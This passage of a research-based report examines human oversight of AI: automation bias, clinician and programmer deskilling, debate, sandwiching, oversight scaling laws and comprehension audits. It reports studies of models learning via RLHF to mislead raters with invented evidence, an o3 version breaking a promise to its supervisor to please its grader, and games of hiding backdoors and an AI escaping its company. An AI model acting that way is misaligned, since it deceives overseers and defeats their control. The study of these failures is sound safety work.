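After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so participants were still neutral about the system even though it was now always wrong.

A calculation shows why the early decline in the system's accuracy was hard to detect. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and her errors are independent of the system's, she will disagree with it on about 26 per cent of recordings when it is 90 per cent accurate, 44 per cent when it is 60 per cent accurate, and 80 per cent when it is always wrong. In successive blocks of ten recordings, she would see roughly three, four, five and then eight disagreements. Only the last increase stands out, and she still has to decide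 whether she or the system is getting worse.

An organisation that collects everyone's answers can detect the decline much sooner. With 48 doctors and ten recordings each, the same assumptions give about 125 disagreements in the first block and 211 in the second. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions. Waymo's engineers similarly found the school bus fault by analysing a rise in the rate of violations.

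#### Why judging first did not help

In the last block, participants who gave their own answer first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the system's answer first. The researchers had expected those who answered first to resist bad advice better.

Their tentative explanation is that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. The judge-first group became less confident in their initial answers even though those answers were as accurate as before. An independent answer protects against a faulty system only if the person is willing to keep it, and these participants had learned that the system was 96 per cent accurate.

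The trial was limited because the system declined quickly and always in the same order, the participants had little information about the patients, and the mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret. Still, the result agrees with the earlier knee and heart studies, in which doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer also did worse than those who saw it first.

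Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's result may still help the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision as well as the AI's result and the final decision. Without the initial decision, which cannot be recovered afterwards, a hospital cannot count good and harmful overrides.

### The ironies of automation

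In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops over months or years. Designers automate the ordinary part of a job and leave a person to take over when the automation fails. The person then gets less practice and follows the process less closely, but the cases that still reach her are unusual and often demand the most skill. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators become less prepared to intervene when it matters as systems become more capable.

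When an operator at the recycling plant sorted by hand, she saw thousands of ordinary batteries a week. With the network in place, she sees only the crushed and half-hidden ones, and she may gradually lose some of her skill. An employee who starts after the network arrives never gets the practice that taught the operator what a battery looks like.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the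 three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

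However, the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and part of the fall there may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

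*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections and calls the evidence contested. One objection is that other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent that the endoscopists had achieved before they had it. A change in patients or workload could explain this, as could the endoscopists becoming less careful.

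*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
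| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been originally, with plausible values from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is still possible. The inexperienced group gained practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of its members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

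The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the software is gone. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, since three months is a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that endoscopists became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI.

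Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and having experts regularly work without AI. The endoscopists in the Polish study already did something similar, since nearly half of their examinations after AI was introduced were unaided. If the fall in detection was real, this amount of unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided practice might work better if people also found out what they had missed.

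### Whether programmers learn the skill at all

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment with software engineers, provides better evidence about people who have yet to learn a skill. According to DevClass (2026), the 52 mainly junior participants did two tasks with a Python library that none had used before, and half could use an AI assistant. All then took a 14-question quiz on skills such as debugging (finding out why a program fails).

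According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which most resemble an overseer's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, so they learned less without saving much time.

How participants used the assistant may have affected their scores. Four who delegated most of the work scored below 40 per cent on average, and five who asked for explanations scored above 65 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, warns that these groups are too small to support a conclusion on their own. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious. Because the experiment covered a single session with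 an unfamiliar library, it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

Whether people understand the particular program in front of them also matters for oversight. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built the game more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

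Among students who used the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. An employer who saw only the finished programs could not tell which students were able to oversee the agent.

Using AI also seems to weaken people's memory of their work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. On a later test, one student in the first group and 12 in the second could not recall any line. But the students without AI had also spent about eight minutes longer on the work.

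Other findings are less worrying. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports no difference in how well people understood short pieces of code with and without AI. Participants reacted 11.2 per cent more slowly with AI, a sign of greater mental workload, although their own ratings did not show this. They were examining existing code instead of writing it, so they may have lost less practice by using AI. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they used debuggers and read documentation less, and more often lost track of what their code was meant to do. They reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs.

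An employer who wants to know whether someone can take over from a system should test that person without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they later did alone. The earlier scores of people who had not used AI slightly underestimated how well they did later.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

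Mitchell and colleagues argue that, together, fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill mean that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires, and developers have left users to cope with this largely by themselves. They also fear a feedback loop. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as a sign of success, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

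Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation carefully and a wrong explanation can mislead her.

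The evidence for their claim is uneven. The planted commands are evidence of approval fatigue within a session, and the mammogram and heart-sound experiments show that people accept bad advice. The evidence that oversight causes lasting damage to skill is much weaker. The Polish study's results have several other possible explanations, the Norwegian trial found no significant loss, and the experiments with programmers were too short to measure one.

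People also catch errors, even in studies that show their weaknesses. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants overruled most of the wrong recommendations, and the endoscopists in the earlier colorectal study made far more good overrides than harmful ones. The endoscopists judged lesions they could see, in a field they knew well, and did not have to approve hundreds of an agent's actions. Their success is a reason to improve the conditions of review before concluding that people cannot review AI systems well.

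Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to improve those conditions but test none of them. One is to have people record their own view before seeing the system's. The heart-sound trial, published three months later, found no improvement in accuracy from this. They also propose measures that depend less on a person's alertness at a given moment, such as limiting what an agent can do without approval or ensuring that the reviewer does not benefit from approving its work.

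They also recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw record of its actions. Anthropic's engineers found some support for this when they designed the auto mode classifier. They let it see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. When they added these, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went too far. They think the extra text made the record harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence.

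No one has tested whether people would also judge better without the explanation, but a reviewer could at least look at the command and what it would affect before reading the agent's explanation. Raw records take longer to read than summaries. If each check took ten minutes instead of two, the 40 reviewers who could just keep up with 1,200 requests an hour would get through 240, or one in five.

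## Checking work the overseer could not do

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she can tell good work from bad. A hospital manager who spends ten minutes instead of two on an AI system's statistical analysis may still not know whether it is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let limited or weaker overseers supervise systems that may outperform them. Many of these methods depend on work being easier to check than to produce.

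### When checking is easier, and when it isn't

Suppose someone wants to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. If she divides by 2, 3, 5 and so on, she finds the answer, 89 × 97, at the twenty-fourth prime. If an AI system gives her the answer, she can check it with one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how the system found it or whether the system is honest.

This advantage disappears if the system reports that 8,627 is prime. She needs all 24 divisions to confirm that by the same method, which is as much work as finding out for herself. Many claims that matter to overseers are like this, such as the claim that a program has no security holes or that a model has no hidden objective. An overseer can reject such a claim after finding one flaw, but has to rule out flaws everywhere before accepting it.

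Checking work can also be harder than producing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one from scratch. Some checks also require evidence that the overseer doesn't have. For example, checking a one-page summary of a novel takes no special skill, but the overseer must have read the novel.

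### Rewarding what looks right

If people cannot check work properly, training on their approval can teach a model to produce work that looks right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. Anything that raises ratings tends to become more common, including errors the raters miss.

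In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgements of this task.

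| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story. In the programming task, the students typically ran two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote more programs that passed the students' tests but failed on harder inputs.

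However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the software cut the stories so short during training that the remaining text lacked the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model did not see the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

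Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the original problem disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they do not dispute that optimising for approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is now better evidence about the special case where neither the model nor its grader can see the information needed to answer the question. An overseer who cannot do the work may be in much the same position as that grader.

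### Models that side with their grader

A model might also learn a more general strategy from training: working out what its grader wants and providing it. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were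 reversed. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from later in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version would have looked trustworthy in a test where it believed the grader valued honesty.

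The researchers ran similar tests with harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

The evidence comes from a single training run on mostly short programming tasks, graded by a program rather than a person, and the trend was weaker in some tasks. But a human overseer's approval can also serve as a reward, and a model that learns to follow its grader's judgments has no incentive to be correct where the grader cannot distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

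### Breaking a task into parts

Most of the aids that researchers have proposed are meant to break a judgement the overseer cannot make into smaller ones she can make. The most direct method is to divide the work. A person who could not check a 300-page contract in one go could check 20 sections of 15 pages, or have AI assistants check them and then examine the assistants' reasons. If a section is still too difficult, she can divide it again. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, use this idea in training. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to evaluate a more capable model, which can then help them evaluate the next one.

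But errors accumulate. If each of the 20 checks is right 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. Some faults also appear only when parts are read together. A definition on page 10 and a payment clause on page 200 may each look harmless but together leave one side liable for everything. Someone has to check how the parts fit together, and that may require the overall understanding that the overseer lacked. If the system under review chooses how to divide the work, it can put the two halves of a problem in different sections.

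### Non-experts tested against experts

To test whether an aid works, researchers need tasks for which they know the right answers and the overseers do not. They therefore often have non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model, then use experts' answers to grade the result. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people question a language model before answering difficult questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). These people did better than either the model alone or people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain may have come from people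 simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

In an invented example of this rule, a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 60 per cent of which are right. The pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 per cent, and the person does not have to detect any errors in the model's reasoning. The rule stops helping once the model can also correctly answer every question the person can.

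Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to a language model. They knew the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

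Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after the conversation, still below the model's 75 per cent. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Judging by their overall score, they rejected its original answer in roughly 103 cases where it was right, so disagreeing with the model lost them more correct answers than it gained.

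In 40 of the 72 successes, non-expert participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together information from several of its replies. In another 20, though, the model simply switched to arguing for the right answer. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that made consistent mistakes or was skilled at deception.

### AI critics and confirmation bias

An AI critic looks for faults in another model's work and reports them to a person, who then only has to judge whether each reported fault is real. If a reviewer alone finds 30 per cent of the faults in a program, and a critic independently finds 60 per cent, together they find 1 − 0.70 × 0.40, or 72 per cent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same faults, or if false reports take up so much of the reviewer's time that she stops reading carefully.

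In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a related aid, a model's own suggestions for checking its work. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw a model's answer and argument, which were right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by the same model, of questions they could look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the only word that differed between the two options.

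The list of suggested questions did not help. Participants who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the questions likely to be useful, so better questions might have helped.

In both groups, research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. This is a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a wrong answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and a person checks three at random. She has a 70 per cent chance of finding all three true. If she takes this as support for the conclusion, her research has made her judgement worse. She would learn more by checking the claim that would have to be false for the other answer to be right.

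Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that seeing answers that were right 75 per cent of the time pulled most people's scores towards 75 per cent.

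### Debate before a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The person may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument, but the opposing system has an incentive to point it out.

Debate can also shorten the judge's work. Suppose one side presents an argument of 1,024 steps and the other side says it contains an error. The judge asks which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step remains, and she checks only that one. This requires a critic that can find the error, a judge who can assess the final step, and an argument that divides into separate steps. Arguments about history or policy often don't divide this way.

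#### What debate has to beat

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate did better, but the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50 per cent. In real use, an adviser would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge can score 75 per cent by always agreeing, and debate is worthwhile only if it does better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had beaten this baseline with a modern frontier model as the adviser.

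The researchers' own experiment with 192 people included a one-round debate. Before talking to the model, half the participants read its arguments for both answers. These participants were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed. The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance.

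#### Judges with opinions of their own

Real judges often start with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with people who already had beliefs about Covid-19. They judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, and people with mainstream beliefs benefited most, improving by 15.2 per cent. This is encouraging, but debate may have helped least where judges' starting beliefs were furthest from the evidence.

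After a debate, human judges in that study were right 70.1 per cent of the time, while language models told to play the part of similar people were right 78.5 per cent. If accuracy were the only concern, this would be a reason to replace the human judges with the models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an experiment published in October 2026, gives a reason for caution. The researchers generated 200 debates in which one AI debater defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, because judges can favour whoever speaks last, and the researchers swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. They recorded each judge's opinion beforehand and hid it from the debaters so they could not tailor their arguments to it. As the title indicates, people corrected their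 judgements through debate and weaker AI models did not.

The two studies are compatible, since an AI judge that already knows the answer may score well even if it cannot learn from the debate. But an overseer cannot already know the answer when the work is beyond its own ability. Many experiments use weak AI models in place of people because people are slow and expensive. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much debate can help human judges.

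Other researchers are less hopeful about human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) treats judges' biases as a threat to debate as a whole. In their review *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list biased judges as a risk of debate between AI agents, along with agents that converge on the same wrong view. If both debaters share a misconception or cooperate to deceive the judge, neither will point out the error.

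### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

How much stronger can a system be before its overseer usually fails? To estimate this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent. They rated both with the Elo system from chess, in which the weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

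Here, "gap" means the difference between the two ratings. With no gap, each side wins half the time. The weaker side's chance of winning falls to 24 per cent at a gap of 200, about 9 per cent at 400 and 1 per cent at 800.

A model may be better at some games than others, so the researchers gave each model separate ratings for guarding and for evading the guard in each game. They then compared these with a general rating based on people's votes between different chatbots' answers. They expected performance in a game to stay poor while models were too weak to understand it, then improve steadily with general ability, and finally level off.

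The first test of this idea used a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Once a model had learned this strategy, becoming more capable did not help it.

The researchers then had language models play four games that resemble oversight. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the guard in general ability:

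| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent. More promisingly, more capable judges did better at debate, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

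#### Climbing in steps

Given the estimates in the table, the guard can work up to a much stronger opponent in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

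Smaller steps help only if the game favours the overseer. If ratings in the game rose point for point with general ability, and equally able sides were equally likely to win, an overseer would have a 9 per cent chance of success against a system 400 points more able. Splitting the gap into four steps of 100 points would give it a 36 per cent chance at each step, but less than a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at all four. If the overseer instead had an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent, a single 400-point step would succeed 91 per cent of the time, and two steps of 200 points would both succeed 94 per cent of the time. Designing tasks that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding steps.

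#### Limits of the estimates

No people took part in these games, and the opponents deceived only because the researchers had instructed them to. The percentages come from lines fitted to the results, and some go beyond anything observed. In the code game, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest guards, so the estimate of 10 per cent is an extrapolation. The chain of steps also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely.

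Recchia and colleagues question the encouraging result for debate. The questions were equally difficult throughout, so stronger judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers. A real overseer faces harder questions as the systems improve. The study is therefore more useful for showing which properties of a task help an overseer than for predicting how often people will succeed.

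### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics comes closest to solving the problem of checking work the overseer could not do. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a computer program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This program is far simpler than the system that found the proof. If it accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it, or whether the author was trying to deceive anyone.

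On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person around 440 years of full-time work. Nobody could have supervised this by reading along, but that wasn't necessary because a computer checked the finished proof.

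#### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A model rewarded in training for accepted proofs would have an incentive to find such gaps.

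A few words in a theorem's statement can change what it establishes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force, but does not settle what happens without one. A later proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who relied heavily on AI, settles the unforced case, as Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A computer can check both proofs, but a mathematician is needed to recognise that they answer different questions and why both matter.

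Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, though it can still require an expert. The statement depends on definitions, such as what counts as a smooth force, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. The difficulty is much greater outside mathematics. Nobody has a complete formal definition of a correct diagnosis or a safe drive past a school bus, so a machine has none to check a system's work against.

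#### What the proof teaches

Mathematicians also want proofs to explain why something is true and to suggest methods for other problems. A proof can pass every formal check without anyone learning either of these things from it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work.

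A video shows that an author can present the result. It is weaker evidence that the author understands it, because the author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions, as in the oral defence of a doctoral thesis, are harder to prepare for.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposed a similar examination for people who use AI to develop AI. Such work is now common. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development as of August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

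They also looked for evidence that leading AI companies were using debate and the other scalable oversight protocols described above, but found no documented case of production use. Companies do use AI models to monitor other models' reasoning, but Bodkin and colleagues do not regard automatic review as a substitute for human understanding. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before any single piece of work becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

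#### How an audit would work

1. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, either at random or because of warning signs.
2. They study its code, records and results without telling the people responsible.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes.
4. The researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers.
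5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect.
6. After a failure, development stops, along with any release that depends on the work, until the team has remedied the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

Auditors could examine only a sample, so they would find widespread problems much more easily than rare ones. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

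#### Evidence that attention is falling

Bodkin and colleagues analysed code that programmers had submitted to open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of the 2024 level for submissions that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest.

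This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but some of the extra code may be routine, and reviewers may discuss more of it elsewhere. People consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of submissions that showed no sign of AI use. The share was about eight points lower for submissions with signs of AI use, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submitted very large quantities of code, the share fell below 30 per cent. None of these figures measures reviewers' understanding, and practices inside AI companies may be quite different.

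#### Objections

One objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI systems, so everyone would fail. Bodkin and colleagues reply that auditors would ask about the design, code, experiments and results, and would not expect anyone to explain a model's behaviour better than the field can.

Researchers might also cram for the meeting, which the short notice is meant to prevent. Auditors who depend on a company for income might be lenient, so the proposal recommends that companies not choose their own auditors. Individual engineers could take the blame for a policy of moving too fast, so the proposal puts the consequences on the organisation and rules out disciplining the people who took part. Competition could still push companies to weaken the standard, and Bodkin and colleagues think that only rules binding on all companies would fully address this.

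The most serious weakness is that no company has tried the audits, so nobody knows how reliably auditors would agree on a grade or how much the audits would slow research. It is also unclear how much safety a pass would provide. An engineer could explain a program's design perfectly and still miss a malicious function that an AI system hid in it. Auditors could measure this by planting faults in some of the work beforehand and comparing how many the passing and failing teams found.

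## How the need for a human partner changes as systems improve

A person who catches a system's mistakes this year may add nothing once the system improves. Chess players, radiologists and programmers have had different experiences working alongside improving systems.

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. People later called such human-computer teams centaurs.

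The best evidence for centaurs, teams of a human and a computer, dates from 2005. In June of that year, Hydra, a chess machine with specially built hardware, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ points to ½. But the correspondence player Arno Nickel, helped by ordinary chess programs, won two games against Hydra and drew a third.

In the same year, the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with computers entered, as did Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), who used three computers. By the Elo formula, an unaided player rated 1,000 points below a grandmaster would expect to score about 0.3 per cent against them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credits their victory to their skill at directing their computers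 to examine positions in depth, which made up for knowing less about chess than their opponents.

This advantage shrank as the programs improved. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that centaurs won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and programs playing alone won 42. Even if all 95 games were between a centaur and a program, equally strong sides would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. In 2017 a program called Zor won another freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, ahead of every centaur. Two tournaments are too few to date the change precisely, but they suggest that by the mid-2010s a person added little in games played over a few hours.

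The likely reason, as with the medical teams, is that the more often the program is right when the two disagree, the better its partner must be at telling good overrides from harmful ones.

Correspondence chess seems to be an exception. Players have days for each move, the international federation lets them use computers, and people still win its titles. They choose the openings and decide which lines their computers should spend hours on. But well over four-fifths of the games in the world championship final that Jon Edwards won in 2022 were draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a team that rarely errs can't do much better than another that rarely errs, whatever its human member contributes. A fairer test would also enter computers that run on the same hardware without human direction, and compare how often they lose with how often the teams do.

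### Breast screening

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to the usual procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images.

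Hernström and colleagues published the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
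| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
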